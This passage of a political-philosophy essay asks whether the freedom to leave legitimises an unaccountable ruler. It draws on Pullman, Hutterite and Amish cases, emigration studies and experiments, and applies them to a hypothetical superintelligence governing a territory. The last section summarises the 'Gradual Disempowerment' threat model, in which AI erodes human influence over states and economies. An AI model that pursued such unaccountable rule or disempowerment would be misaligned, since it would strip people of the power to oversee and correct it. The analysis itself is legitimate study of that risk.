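When Ely visited, unskilled labourers earned $1.30 a day and many mechanics earned $2.50 or $2.75. He thought the town did little for the labourers. The cheapest flat, with two rooms, cost $4.50 a month, and a five-room cottage cost $17. Ely guessed rents were about three-fifths of Chicago's. The table is based on 26 working days a month and includes a hypothetical pay cut of a quarter to show the effect on a tenant whose rent stays the same.

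| Worker and home | Monthly pay | Monthly rent | Rent as share of pay | Share after the invented cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labourer in a two-room flat | $33.80 | $4.50 | 13% | 18% |
| Labourer in a five-room cottage | $33.80 | $17 | 50% | 67% |
| Mechanic on $2.50 a day in a five-room cottage | $65 | $17 | 26% | 35% |

Because his rent stays the same, the mechanic loses a quarter of his pay but a third of what he has left after rent. Pullman's tenants had a similar problem after a recession began in 1893. The company reduced wages but not rents, according to Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike*.

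The tenants were as free to leave as they had been in 1884, but leaving was worth less because the recession had also made work scarce elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, the ruler could make an ordinary resident's life worse by 40 before she would do better to go. If a slump lowers the value of her life outside from 70 to 40, that margin grows to 70. A slump may also give the ruler a reason to make her life worse. The same recession that left the company's workers with the fewest other places to go also made the company want to save money. A superintelligence might face a similar situation if a drought or a war affected its territory and the neighbouring countries at the same time.

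Workers could leave the company's houses without leaving its workshops. The company's published defence, *The Strike at Pullman*, pointed out that only a third of its shop employees were tenants. The other two-thirds had a different landlord but still had to accept the wage cuts. A tenant who quit had to look for a new job and perhaps a new home at the same time. A tenant who stayed and complained knew the company could evict him on ten days' notice.

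The workers turned to voice, organising in March 1894 for the first time in the town's history, according to the federal commission's report excerpted in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*. They joined the American Railway Union in large numbers because they were unhappy with their wages, rents and treatment in the workshops. They went on strike on 11 May. The union then boycotted trains that included Pullman cars, which disrupted railways across the country.

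The company refused to let anyone else judge the dispute. It said that it was making cars at a loss and that no outsider's opinion could change that. But George Pullman, its president, admitted in his *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission* (1894) that the company as a whole had made money over the previous year. He also said that the size of the losses would not have affected his view of arbitration, because this was a matter "that the company should decide for itself". The Civic Federation, which was trying to arrange a settlement, suggested that competition should affect rents as well as wages. According to the Illinois State Museum's excerpts, the company replied that the two were separate matters. The company might have been losing money on its contracts, and a landlord in Chicago might also have refused to lower the rent, but a worker there could have looked for another landlord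 without leaving the neighbourhood.

The strike failed. About 3,100 Pullman employees lost at least $350,000 in wages, according to the U.S. Strike Commission's *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute*. That is about $113 each, or more than three months' pay for a labourer at the rate Ely reported. Anyone who wanted work afterwards had to leave the union. These workers had some power over the company because it needed people to build its cars. A superintelligence with its own robots would not need human workers, so a strike would put no pressure on it.

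In its 1895 *Report from the Commission to Investigate the Chicago Strike*, the U.S. Strike Commission advised employers to raise wages voluntarily when they could, give reasons for reductions, and consult their workers at proper times. An employer could do all this, as the superintelligence in the standing example gladly would, and still be unaccountable.

Ely had recommended something stronger nine years before the strike. He thought it feasible to turn the town's "despotism" into a democracy, or at least a constitutional monarchy. He gave the example of Guise in France, where workers elected the committees that managed a similar settlement. Without such a change, he expected trouble even from well-meaning employers, because he thought people with unlimited power abuse it under pressure.

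Until the recession, the company had reasons of both kindness and profit to look after the town. For instance, it found that watering the streets paid for itself because less dust meant less repainting. Since either motive was enough to keep the streets clean, a resident in 1884 could not have found out whether the company did it for her sake or its own until the two motives conflicted.

This makes a long record of good government less reassuring than it looks. The residents of the territory might have had fifty years of excellent hospitals, but if the hospitals had never conflicted with the system's other goals, residents could infer little about what it would do if they did. The example assumes that the ruler never goes wrong, but the residents cannot know that. Pullman is an imperfect guide, because nobody thought the company was purely benevolent, and a ruler that cared only about its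 residents would not have squeezed them as Pullman did. But the freedom to leave protected Pullman's tenants least when they most needed it, and the territory's residents would need some protection in case they were wrong about their ruler.

Neither the residents' freedom to leave nor the strike ended the company's rule over the town. The attorney general of Illinois sued the company, and in October 1898 the state's Supreme Court ruled against it in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*. The company's charter let it make railway cars and own whatever land it needed for that purpose. The company argued that it had to build a town, because there were no more than 25 houses within two miles and skilled men would not come without homes. It also said that the houses were not a profitable investment, although Ely had been emphatically assured that the whole establishment was very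 profitable. The majority answered that private builders and shopkeepers would have met the workers' needs if the company had left them room. Even if the company meant well, the majority thought it was against public policy for one corporation to own all of a town's streets, homes and shops.

The three dissenting judges in *People ex rel. Moloney* stressed what the company had given its employees, including free use of parks and recreation grounds and rent-free rooms for a library. Many residents valued these benefits. But the majority's objection did not depend on whether the company treated its tenants well or whether they could leave. Acting on that objection also required a court with authority over the company, and no court has authority over the superintelligence.

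### Leaving a Hutterite colony with nothing

The Hutterites are a Christian group who hold their property in common as part of their religion. Their founder, Jakob Hutter, was burned at the stake in 1536, and they now live mostly in farming colonies in Canada and the United States. According to *The Hutterian Brethren*, a history from the University of Alberta, they believe that life outside their colonies is full of social problems and misery and that living communally brings people closer to God.

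A colony has about 100 people, and its members have more say than Pullman's tenants did. The Federal Court's *Reverend Joseph K. Wipf v. The Queen* (1973), a Canadian tax case, describes a colony called Lakeside whose members elected its trustees at an annual meeting. Under the church's 1950 constitution, the male members of each colony voted on whom to admit. Anyone who joined gave the colony everything they owned and anything they later earned or inherited. In return, the colony provided food, clothing, housing and medical care, and educated the children. Members had no savings, insurance or pensions, and they took nothing with them if they left or were expelled.

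In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba who had adopted the beliefs of another church. The colony had expelled them and refused their request for a share of the property they had helped build up through years of work.

The court sided with the colony. In the majority judgment, quoted in the Federal Court of Appeal's *Reverend Joseph K. Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), Justice Roland Ritchie accepted that the farm was prosperous but denied that it was a commercial enterprise whose members were entitled to a share of the profits. He called the colony "merely an arm of the church" and could not see it as any kind of partnership known to the law. The men had agreed to its rules when they joined, and on this view they had no share to take with them.

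Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented. He thought freedom of religion includes the freedom to give up a religion, and that a church cannot make rules that deprive its members of that freedom. In his view, the colony's rules made it almost impossible for members to reject its teachings, because anyone who did so lost everything.

Both opinions have some merit. If every leaver could claim an equal share, a few departures might force a colony to sell land that the other members lived on. The rule therefore protects people who want to live as Hutterites, though it also holds back those who don't. But the community itself imposes this exit cost, which falls hardest on the people who have worked there longest. A man who loses his faith at fifty has no money, no pension and nowhere to live, and his brothers may be among those who expelled him.

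The two tax judgments differ on whether the farm's profit ever belonged to the members. In 1973 the Federal Court held that each member earned an equal share of the profit and then gave it to the colony. On that view, a leaver abandons decades of his own earnings. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision two years later, holding that members received only their keep and had never been entitled to the profit. The man of fifty is equally poor either way. The superintelligence could similarly tell its residents that everything they have comes from the system, so none of it is theirs to take abroad. That would make leaving difficult even if the border stayed open.

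Colonies can afford to help members leave, and they do so when they approve of the reason. When a colony grows too large, some members leave to found a "daughter" colony, and the original colony gives them money and other material help. People who leave the faith receive nothing. A colony could give each of them enough to live on for a year without breaking up the farm, which seems to me better than giving them an equal share or nothing. Kukathas, who thinks formal exit is enough, would leave the decision to the colony.

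In a later case, a Manitoba colony, also called Lakeside but separate from the Alberta one in the tax cases, told Daniel Hofer Sr. and several of his supporters that they were no longer members. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, the colony gave them no notice of any meeting because it thought that he had removed himself from membership and that three members had automatically lost theirs by supporting him. It also ordered three young people who were not yet members to leave, without warning. According to a judgment quoted in *The Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer*, the defendants wanted to go on living in the colony and, unlike the men in *Hofer v. Hofer*, did not ask for a share of the property. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed their appeal and dismissed the colony's action, with one judge dissenting.

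Hofer and his supporters needed protection from expulsion, so the right to leave was no use to them. Only a court outside the colony could protect them. In the territory, the superintelligence would decide such a dispute itself.

### People raised inside

The men in *Hofer v. Hofer* had joined their church as adults, but they had grown up in it, so whether they chose freely depends partly on their childhood. *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) raised this issue about the Amish, who live in farming communities and avoid much modern technology. Three Amish fathers in Wisconsin refused to send their children, aged 14 or 15, to school after the eighth grade, although state law required them to attend until 16. A court fined each father five dollars.

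The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that high school would expose the children to values that conflicted with their faith at a crucial age, and that the Amish already trained them well for the life they were likely to lead. Wisconsin objected that children who later left the community would be badly prepared for life outside it. Burger found this speculative because nobody had shown that many were leaving or that those who left became a burden on the public. He also thought outside employers would value people raised to be reliable and hard-working.

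That answers a worry about whether leavers can find work, but it is not much evidence about which jobs they can get. An Amish boy who leaves at 20 may do well as a carpenter, but he will have a lot of schooling to catch up on if he wants to be a doctor.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the court had treated the case as a dispute between the parents and the state. He thought the children's wishes mattered, since a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut and would have to break with the Amish tradition to do so. Of the three children, only Frieda Yoder had testified that she shared her parents' religious objection to high school. Douglas accepted the result in her case but wanted the lower courts to hear from the other two. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nobody had raised the issue of a conflict between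 parents and children.

Asking the children would have been better, but it would not have settled whether they were choosing freely. Frieda had spent her whole life among the Amish and loved the people whose way of life she was being asked about. That doesn't make her answer insincere. Most people get their values from the families they grow up in, and a girl from a secular home who says she wants to go to high school has been influenced by her upbringing too.

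The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies the Amish, estimates that about 85 per cent or more of Amish children join the church as adults. They join by being baptised, usually in their late teens or early twenties. People who leave after baptism may be shunned, but those who decline it generally are not. Choosing baptism is a much better basis for consent than continuing to live somewhere, because a young person knows that she is making a decision and what she is promising, and she can refuse without losing all contact with her family.

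Such a high retention rate may mean that people value the community, or that they find it hard to leave. The Amish have close families and neighbours who will rebuild a burnt barn, and many would lose more by moving to a city than they would gain. But the rate would also be high if people had little schooling, few friends outside and a strong fear of what leaving would do to their parents. Stricter Amish groups often keep a larger share of their children than more relaxed ones do, perhaps because they are more rewarding to belong to, or perhaps because they are harder to leave. Since a high retention rate is consistent with both explanations, it does not resolve Okin's worry about girls who are unable to leave.

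The superintelligence might keep 99 per cent of the people born in its territory. Unlike the Amish, it would have no reason to limit their schooling, and it could teach every child the languages and skills needed abroad. It could also pay for every 18-year-old to spend a year in another country. If nearly all of them came home, that would be better evidence than the Amish figure, just as people who returned to Pullman were better evidence than people who had never left. But a woman who came home at 19 could judge her ruler only by what it had done so far. The families who went back to Pullman in 1884 for the clean air could not have known what the company would do in a recession.

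## What studies of leaving have measured

Researchers can learn little about why people stay from retention rates like that of the Amish. They can learn more by studying what happens when some people leave. Some have compared places that lost many residents with similar places that lost few. Others have run laboratory experiments in which people could move between groups or vote on a rule. One team has asked students what it would take for them to quit social media.

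The evidence that departures make rulers govern better is mixed, and people who could leave but stay are sometimes far from content. Both findings are disappointing for a defender of the open border in the standing example. If departures did improve government, the border would protect even the residents who stay.

### East Germany in 1989

Hirschman's better-known thesis was that exit weakens voice, and East Germany long seemed to fit it. The government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep people in, but some critics still reached West Germany, where they could no longer protest at home. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans began travelling through Hungary to the West in large numbers. Demonstrations in East Germany then grew, though they should have faded if leaving were simply an alternative to protesting. In Leipzig, some demonstrators shouted that they wanted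 to get out, and others that they were staying. The Wall opened in November, and communist rule soon ended.

In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) revised his theory in response. He concluded that mass flight and mass protest had together brought down the regime, although people had previously experienced them mainly as alternatives.

In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, the sociologist Steven Pfaff argues that the exodus encouraged protest by giving people a focal point, an event that many could react to at once without having to organise first. Someone who hates her government may still not march, because she doesn't know whether anyone will join her. When thousands of people leave within weeks, she learns how widespread the discontent is, and she knows that her neighbours have learned it too. Most theories of protest predict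 instead that an open exit will quieten people, because leaving is easier than resisting.

Departures could also weaken protest, even on this account. If most of the young adults in a town had gone, few people would have been left to march with. So the effect may depend on how many people leave and how quickly.

How much the exodus contributed to the East German government's fall is hard to tell, because the economy was also failing and the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops to rescue the government. The case shows that leaving and protesting can grow together. But since the exodus helped remove the government, it is not an example of exit making a ruler govern better. The superintelligence also doesn't have the reason to fear a crowd that the East German government had.

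The demonstrators who shouted that they were staying are also a problem for the argument from residence. They meant that they would remain and change the country, not that they accepted the government's authority.

### Swedish emigration and politics at home

Sweden provides better evidence about gradual change, because researchers can compare many places that lost different numbers of people. About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mainly to the United States. That was a quarter of the country's average population over the period. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) studies how their departure affected politics in the places they left, using parish registers and passenger lists covering 1.1 million emigrants to compare roughly 2,400 municipalities.

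Karadja and Prawitz relied on weather that made people leave for reasons unrelated to local politics. Comparing the places that lost the most people with those that lost the fewest would have been misleading, because a harsh landlord might drive his workers to America or prevent them from going, and either way he would also affect whether they joined a union.

Between 1864 and 1867, unusual frosts ruined Swedish harvests. For each month of the growing season, the researchers checked whether a place had far more frosty days than was normal there. A ruined harvest could affect politics directly by making people poorer, and so could living near a port, so they controlled for both and used only the combination of frost and closeness to a port. Frost drove away more people in places closer to Gothenburg or Malmö, the main ports for emigrants. Economists call such a combination an instrument, and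 it shows the effect of emigration only if it affects politics through emigration alone.

A few cold years raised emigration for decades because emigrants helped others to follow. They wrote home about jobs and sent prepaid tickets, and at times up to half of all travellers used such tickets. Places that lost more people in the 1870s therefore kept losing more people afterwards.

| Outcome | Increase in emigration | Estimated effect |
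|---|---|---|
| Membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | Doubled | 2.3 percentage points higher |
| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10% | 0.32 points higher |
| Vote for left-wing parties, 1911–1921 | 10% | 1.2 points higher |
| Turnout in national elections, 1911–1921 | 10% | 0.8 points higher |
| Local welfare spending per head, 1919 | Doubled | 1.1 kronor higher, or 40% of the average |
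| Small municipality choosing representative democracy, 1919 | Doubled | 4.7 points more likely |

The effect on union and party membership is large. It would move an average municipality to about the 90th percentile.

In 1918, a year before local democracy, municipalities gave richer voters up to 40 times as many votes as poorer ones, and many people had no vote at all. Even so, places with more emigration spent more on welfare. This is the result most relevant to the superintelligence. If the estimate is right, local elites gave more to people who had almost no power to vote them out. That would support the case for exit, though Karadja and Prawitz say they cannot rule out explanations other than concessions by the elites.

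They think better outside options are part of the explanation. Employers could sack, evict and blacklist union members, but a worker with a cousin in Minnesota had somewhere to go. In Ljusne, the main employer owned every building in town and banned political and union organising. After a clash with the local Social Democrats in 1906, leading activists lost their jobs and others faced eviction. More than a hundred workers left for America. One organiser said that he and his comrades had only two places in the world, "Ljusne or America". Stockholm unions ran English classes and helped their members emigrate.

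Karadja and Prawitz also tested other explanations. The effect on membership persisted even when they assumed that none of the emigrants would have joined, which counts against the possibility that those who remained only looked more organised because the people least interested in politics had left. Free churches and temperance lodges didn't grow, although both had strong American influences and would be expected to grow if emigrants were sending American ideas home.

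Members of the Swedish parliament repeatedly tried and failed to restrict emigration. In 1913 a public commission published a 21-volume report that recommended improving ordinary people's lives so that they would stay. Earlier, in 1904, the agriculture minister had discussed whether the state should help poor farmers buy plots big enough to live on, or smaller ones that would leave them needing work on someone else's land. The second option suggests that a ruler that wants people to stay may prefer to keep them dependent.

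Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) disputes the Swedish results in a comment also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, arguing that the relationship disappears once any one of several errors is corrected. In an earlier version, he estimated that about 30 per cent of emigrants were missing from the data. He also objects that the study did not control for movement within Sweden, and that the combination of frost and nearby ports predicts emigration too weakly to be useful.

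Karadja and Prawitz (2020) answered an earlier version of this critique in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*. They reported two tests in which the missing emigrants did not bias the results. They also said that his stricter controls removed most of the variation between places needed for a precise estimate, and that their findings held when they controlled for frost in other ways. Their reply came before the 2022 version of the critique, so it cannot settle the whole dispute. The Ljusne case shows that emigration could protect activists, but how much emigration changed Swedish politics overall is less certain.

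### Planters after the Mississippi flood

In the American South, landowners who lost workers could also reduce the number they needed. In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) studied how the flood affected Black workers and the white planters who employed them.

Before the flood, planters kept workers partly by making it hard to leave and partly by protecting them from other white people's violence. Hornbeck and Naidu represent this with a simple equation:

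Local wage = wage elsewhere − value of the planter's protection − cost of moving

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker could earn 10 dollars a week in Chicago, values the planter's protection at 2 dollars a week, and would lose the equivalent of 3 dollars a week by moving, with the cost of the move spread over the years he would spend there. The planter can keep him by paying 5 dollars a week. Protection and the cost of moving both let the planter pay less without losing the worker, although the first is a benefit to the worker and the second a burden. The protection was valuable only because the law did so little to protect Black people.

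The flood reduced both the value of the planter's protection and the cost of moving. Many workers had already lost their homes, so they gave up less by moving on. In the three worst-hit states, the Red Cross housed 45 per cent of the flooded areas' Black population in refugee camps, which local planters effectively controlled. Guards forced people to work and beat some who tried to leave, and planters could apply to have their labourers sent back. One of the country's largest cotton plantations moved its workers by special train to a camp of its own. After this, few workers trusted the planters to protect them. If the value of protection and the cost of moving each fell to 1 dollar in the example, the planter would have to pay 8 dollars instead of 5.

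Hornbeck and Naidu followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. They compared flooded counties with others in the same state that had started out similar. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it was still lower in 1970. They also traced individuals from one census to the next and found that Black residents of flooded counties were 13.9 percentage points more likely to leave their county, while white residents were no more likely to.

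Planters in the flooded counties then bought more machinery. The difference was clear by 1940, when the estimates imply an extra 0.04 tractors per farm, and it kept growing, reaching an extra 0.62 in 1970. Unflooded counties near other large southern rivers showed no similar change, so the results probably don't reflect something that was happening along rivers anyway.

The planters had not wanted this change, and the departures did them some harm. If they had expected machines to make them richer, the price of their land should have jumped soon after the flood, but it didn't. The planter LeRoy Percy called the loss of labour the most serious problem facing planters in the flooded area.

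But it is unclear whether the workers who stayed gained. The census had no county wage figures. The value of crops per person rose a lot, which fits with higher pay, but planters could have kept the gains. There is some evidence that mobility helped in another way. Karadja and Prawitz cite the economist Robert Margo's finding that the threat of Black families leaving limited how far southern officials could discriminate against them in school spending.

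Planters who lost workers could therefore make staying more attractive or depend less on those who might leave. Each tractor made the next departure matter less. The superintelligence would start with the independence from workers that the planters were moving toward, because its robots would already be doing the work.

### Moving freely between groups

Rulers, employers, wages and the weather all change at once in real migrations, but researchers in a laboratory can keep most things fixed and make leaving free. The economists Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach did this in an experiment published in 2006. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in seven European countries.

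Twelve people played a game of 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between two groups, then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the chosen group's common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, whether or not they had contributed.

If all twelve players are in one group and each contributes 20 tokens, each gets back 32. But a player who keeps her 20 while the other eleven contribute ends up with about 49. So each player has a reason to keep her tokens, even though everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does.

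Players in both groups then received another 20 tokens. In one group, they simply kept the tokens and could do nothing about free riders. In the other, they could spend some of them on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on punishing a player took three from her. If four players each spent two tokens on punishing a free rider, she would lose 24 and be worse off than if she had contributed.

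In the first round of the original experiment, only 37 per cent of players chose the group with punishment. By the last round, 93 per cent had joined it. The table compares the original results with those from four of the seven later laboratories.

| Laboratory | Chose group with sanctions, last round | Average contribution, with and without sanctions | Average earnings, with and without sanctions |
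|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2006 | 93% | 19.3 and 3.2 | 51.4 and 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 and 2.0 | 50.1 and 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 and 1.3 | 45.3 and 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 and 2.4 | 45.8 and 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 and 2.2 | 42.6 and 41.3 |

The original study had 84 participants, and the replication had 1,008. In five of the seven laboratories, the results met every criterion that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions still earned more on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

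This is encouraging for anyone who thinks that free people would choose a government with power over them. The players could leave whenever they liked, and most of them moved to the group where others could punish them. They also learned from experience. Before the fifth round of the original experiment, players in the group with sanctions earned less than those in the other group, because punishing was expensive and contributions were still low. Later they earned more. Each player could see both groups' average results before choosing, which is much more than most emigrants know about a foreign country.

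The few players who stayed in the group without sanctions earned barely more than 40 tokens, the amount they would have earned if nobody had contributed. The freedom to move helped most players find a better arrangement, but it did not improve the one they left.

The power that players accepted was also quite unlike the superintelligence's, because any member could punish any other. Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest testing what happens when people can also choose a group with a central authority. That authority might govern better than the players did, since some players in such games punish people who have contributed generously. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr, an economist at the University of Zurich, and a colleague, such punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on the punishments. But neither experiment tests whether people would choose a punisher they could never punish or replace.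 Players in the replication could also move without giving anything up, so it provides little evidence about people who would have to sell a house or leave a parent.

### A rule that people had voted for

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) tested whether people respond differently to a rule because they chose it. This bears on an argument that a defender of the superintelligence could make if it banned wood fires on smoky days, which is that a vote would have added nothing because the valley's residents might have chosen the same ban.

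In one study, 276 students at Brown University played in groups of four. In each round, a student played a prisoner's dilemma with one other member of her group. Both chose whether to cooperate or defect, and each then received the points shown below.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| She defects | 60, or 48 with the fine | 40 |

Students played a game in which a selfish player always does better by defecting, although both players would gain if both cooperated. By the tenth round, only 7 per cent of students were cooperating. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine would make cooperating worthwhile for a player who is almost sure that the other will cooperate too.

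Groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people, who would have behaved well anyway. Dal Bó and colleagues controlled for this by having a computer decide at random whether to count each group's votes. When the computer ignored the votes, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The researchers could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because their group had chosen it and others because the computer had.

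Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if their group had chosen it, and 58 per cent if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent, so the group's choice made no difference to them at first. Some of them cooperated more in later rounds, partly because they kept meeting people who cooperated.

Groups that chose the fine cooperated about 55 percentage points more than groups that rejected it. The researchers attribute about 36 points of this difference to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and 4 to differences between the people in the groups.

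*The Democracy Effect* later re-analyzed the same data and confirmed the result. But it found no such effect in another experiment, in which people's pay for a task didn't depend on how hard others worked. Voting may therefore help most when people need to cooperate, as the valley's households do when they all have to put out their fires.

The superintelligence could lose some of this willing cooperation even if it chose the same laws the residents would have chosen. It might make up for the loss by enforcing its laws better. It could also hold a vote and then decide for itself, but residents would then be in much the same position as the students whose votes the computer ignored.

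Participants in this experiment couldn't leave, so it doesn't show whether choosing a government by moving would have the same effect as choosing a law by voting. Cooperation also doesn't show that a rule is legitimate, since people might cooperate more with an unjust rule because they had voted for it. The 14 points measure a benefit of giving people a say, but they don't establish that people have a right to one.

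### Wanting to stay and wishing it didn't exist

Economists usually estimate what a free product is worth to someone by asking how much money she would accept to give it up. A student who wants 50 dollars to leave Instagram for a month seems to value a month of Instagram at 50 dollars. By the same reasoning, a resident's reluctance to leave the territory would measure how much she likes its government.

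Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a serious problem with this reasoning. In their experiments on TikTok and Instagram, college students had a financial reason to answer truthfully. Both platforms made students better off by the usual measure, which assumes that everyone else will keep using the platform. But a student who leaves alone may miss invitations and jokes and feel excluded, which wouldn't happen if nobody used the platform. When the researchers counted this harm to non-users, both platforms made students worse off overall. The paper also reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

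An invented example shows that these preferences are consistent, though they can seem contradictory. Let a world without the platform have a value of zero, and suppose that one student values the alternatives as follows.

| Invented case | Value to her |
|---|---|
| She and her friends all use the platform | −10 |
| She quits and her friends keep using it | −60 |
| Nobody uses it | 0 |

She would need at least 50 dollars to quit alone, since quitting takes her from −10 to −60, but she would pay up to 10 dollars for everyone to quit. The 50 dollars reflects how bad it is to be left out, which can happen only because the platform exists. She wishes that nobody had invented it, even though she uses it every day and could delete it in a minute.

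This supports Lazar's point that a person may accept an arrangement only because other people have. It is also stronger evidence against treating staying as approval than Hume's peasant is, because poverty doesn't keep the student there. Leaving is legal and free, and the student has plenty of other ways to spend an evening.

The same thing could happen in the territory. In the earlier invented example, an ordinary resident valued life at 100 inside and 60 if she left. Suppose she would value it at 110 if the residents kept their hospitals but replaced the superintelligence with a government they controlled. She stays because 100 is more than 60. Nobody could learn about the 110 from watching her stay, because she can't bring about that change alone. All ten million residents might feel the same way and still stay.

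They might also all prefer the superintelligence, and then too nobody would leave. Staying is compatible with either view.

Students could live without TikTok, but the residents need somebody to run the courts, so they have to compare the superintelligence with another government, not with nothing. Students at American colleges may also care more than other people about being left out of social media. But the residents would have even more to lose by leaving alone, because their families and jobs are in the superintelligence's territory.

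### When leaving improves government

Unlike the archbishop of Salzburg, Swedish landowners and officials wanted people to stay. The landowners needed farmhands, and the officials worried about losing young men who would otherwise do military service, so both had a reason to listen. The Mississippi planters needed workers just as badly at first, but machines gradually ended that need.

Mechanisation can't fully explain why Sweden and the Delta differed, since Swedish farms also replaced some labour with equipment. Swedish workers could also more easily turn a stronger bargaining position into lasting gains. Their employers punished union members, and until 1885 strikers risked forced labour, but by 1900 Sweden had a growing labour movement, and within two decades it had equal voting rights. Most southern states had taken the vote away from Black citizens by 1900, and those who complained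 risked violence, so when Black workers became scarcer, the ones who remained had few safe ways to demand better treatment. Two cases can't prove that this difference explains the outcomes, but it fits Hirschman's revised view that leaving is most powerful when people can also protest.

Making it easier to leave probably helps up to a point. The organisers in Ljusne could take risks because they had somewhere to go, but if every organiser emigrates, nobody is left to organise. Karadja and Prawitz cite research by Anelli and Peri which found that emigration from Italy during the recession that began in 2008 held back political change there. This fits Taylor's prediction that easier exit can at first hurt people who stay.

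In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues against the view that people get power only from being able to leave easily. He thinks that limited opportunities to leave can push people to act together. A parent who can't afford to move, for example, has a reason to spend her evenings improving the local school. A government that made leaving easier could therefore face less organised criticism. This doesn't mean that trapping people is good for them, since many trapped people suffer in silence. None of these studies identifies how easy leaving would have to be for the gains to outweigh the loss of organised criticism.

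Even a ruler that cared about departures would learn from them only about problems that people could solve by leaving. If the territory's residents wanted to govern themselves together, and would lose their friends and hospitals by leaving one at a time, the superintelligence could not learn what they wanted from the number of departures. Similarly, Instagram's managers could have watched their users for years without discovering how many wished the platform didn't exist, which Bursztyn and colleagues learned by asking them.

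## What leaving a superintelligent ruler would require

In some of the earlier cases, outsiders removed an obstacle to leaving. The King of Prussia gave the Salzburg exiles land, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Alabama's debt law. Nobody could remove such an obstacle for the territory's residents without the superintelligence's permission or power comparable to its own.

A resident would have effective exit only if she had somewhere to go that the ruler did not control and could bear any fall in living standards. The ruler must not have shaped her judgement about whether to leave. Her children would need a fair chance wherever she took them, and she would need to be free to come back. The ruler would also have to be unable to take any of this away. The table applies these conditions to the three variants of the standing example.

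| Condition | Human-governed variant | Single-ruler variant | Ungoverned variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination outside the ruler's control | Yes in law, though its effects may cross the border | None | Yes, until the ruler wants the land |
| Bearable loss | For some people | No loss, because the ruler is the same | For hardly anyone |
| Judgement the ruler has not shaped | Partly, if people hear from abroad | No | Only through people who have left |
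| Fair chance for children | Depends on their skills and on foreign visas | They cannot get away either | No, unless they can move back |
| Freedom to return | If the ruler keeps its promise | Makes no difference | Essential, and depends on the ruler |
| Guarantee the ruler cannot revoke | Only if outsiders can enforce it | No | No |

### Somewhere the ruler does not control

In the human-governed variant, neighbouring states make their own laws, so an emigrant is no longer subject to the system's decisions, though the system may still affect her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could take influence away from people without attacking anybody.

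"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both need human work. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, which gives people money to spend, and governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that still relied on people would lose out to those that didn't. People could then lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In the milder version of this future, crime falls and public services improve while citizens become less and less able to affect what their government does, which is close to life in the territory.

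The emigrant's new country would have to compete with the territory she left. If it kept human officials and generals, it might become poorer and weaker than a neighbour that replaced them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They quote another study's remark that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Her new government might therefore hand over its decisions to AI, leaving her under AI rule again.

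Prices could also affect her, because AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose she spends half her income on rent, food and heating, and the territory's demand for land and power doubles the price of all three. They would then take all her income, even though she no longer has to obey the ruler's laws. Culture might be just as hard to escape. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may one day need AI to take part in some of it, as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

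In August 2026 Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, replied that this argument underestimates democracy. Voters don't want to starve, so if AI displaced their labour they would vote for redistribution, which would keep them the economy's main customers. Kulveit and colleagues had compared governments funded by AI to oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Goldstein and Salib answered that the comparison holds only when the income comes from abroad and few citizens help produce it. If citizens own the AI systems, a government that taxes those systems still needs the citizens' cooperation.

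This is a good reply for a large democracy with its own AI industry, but it is less reassuring for a small neighbour of the territory. A country that lived on what the superintelligence paid for its minerals would have the kind of foreign income that lets a government neglect its people. Goldstein and Salib also think people might earn high wages even if AI could do every job better, because AI systems would concentrate on their most valuable work and leave other jobs to people. They concede that the effect reverses if the supply of something people need to live limits AI labour.

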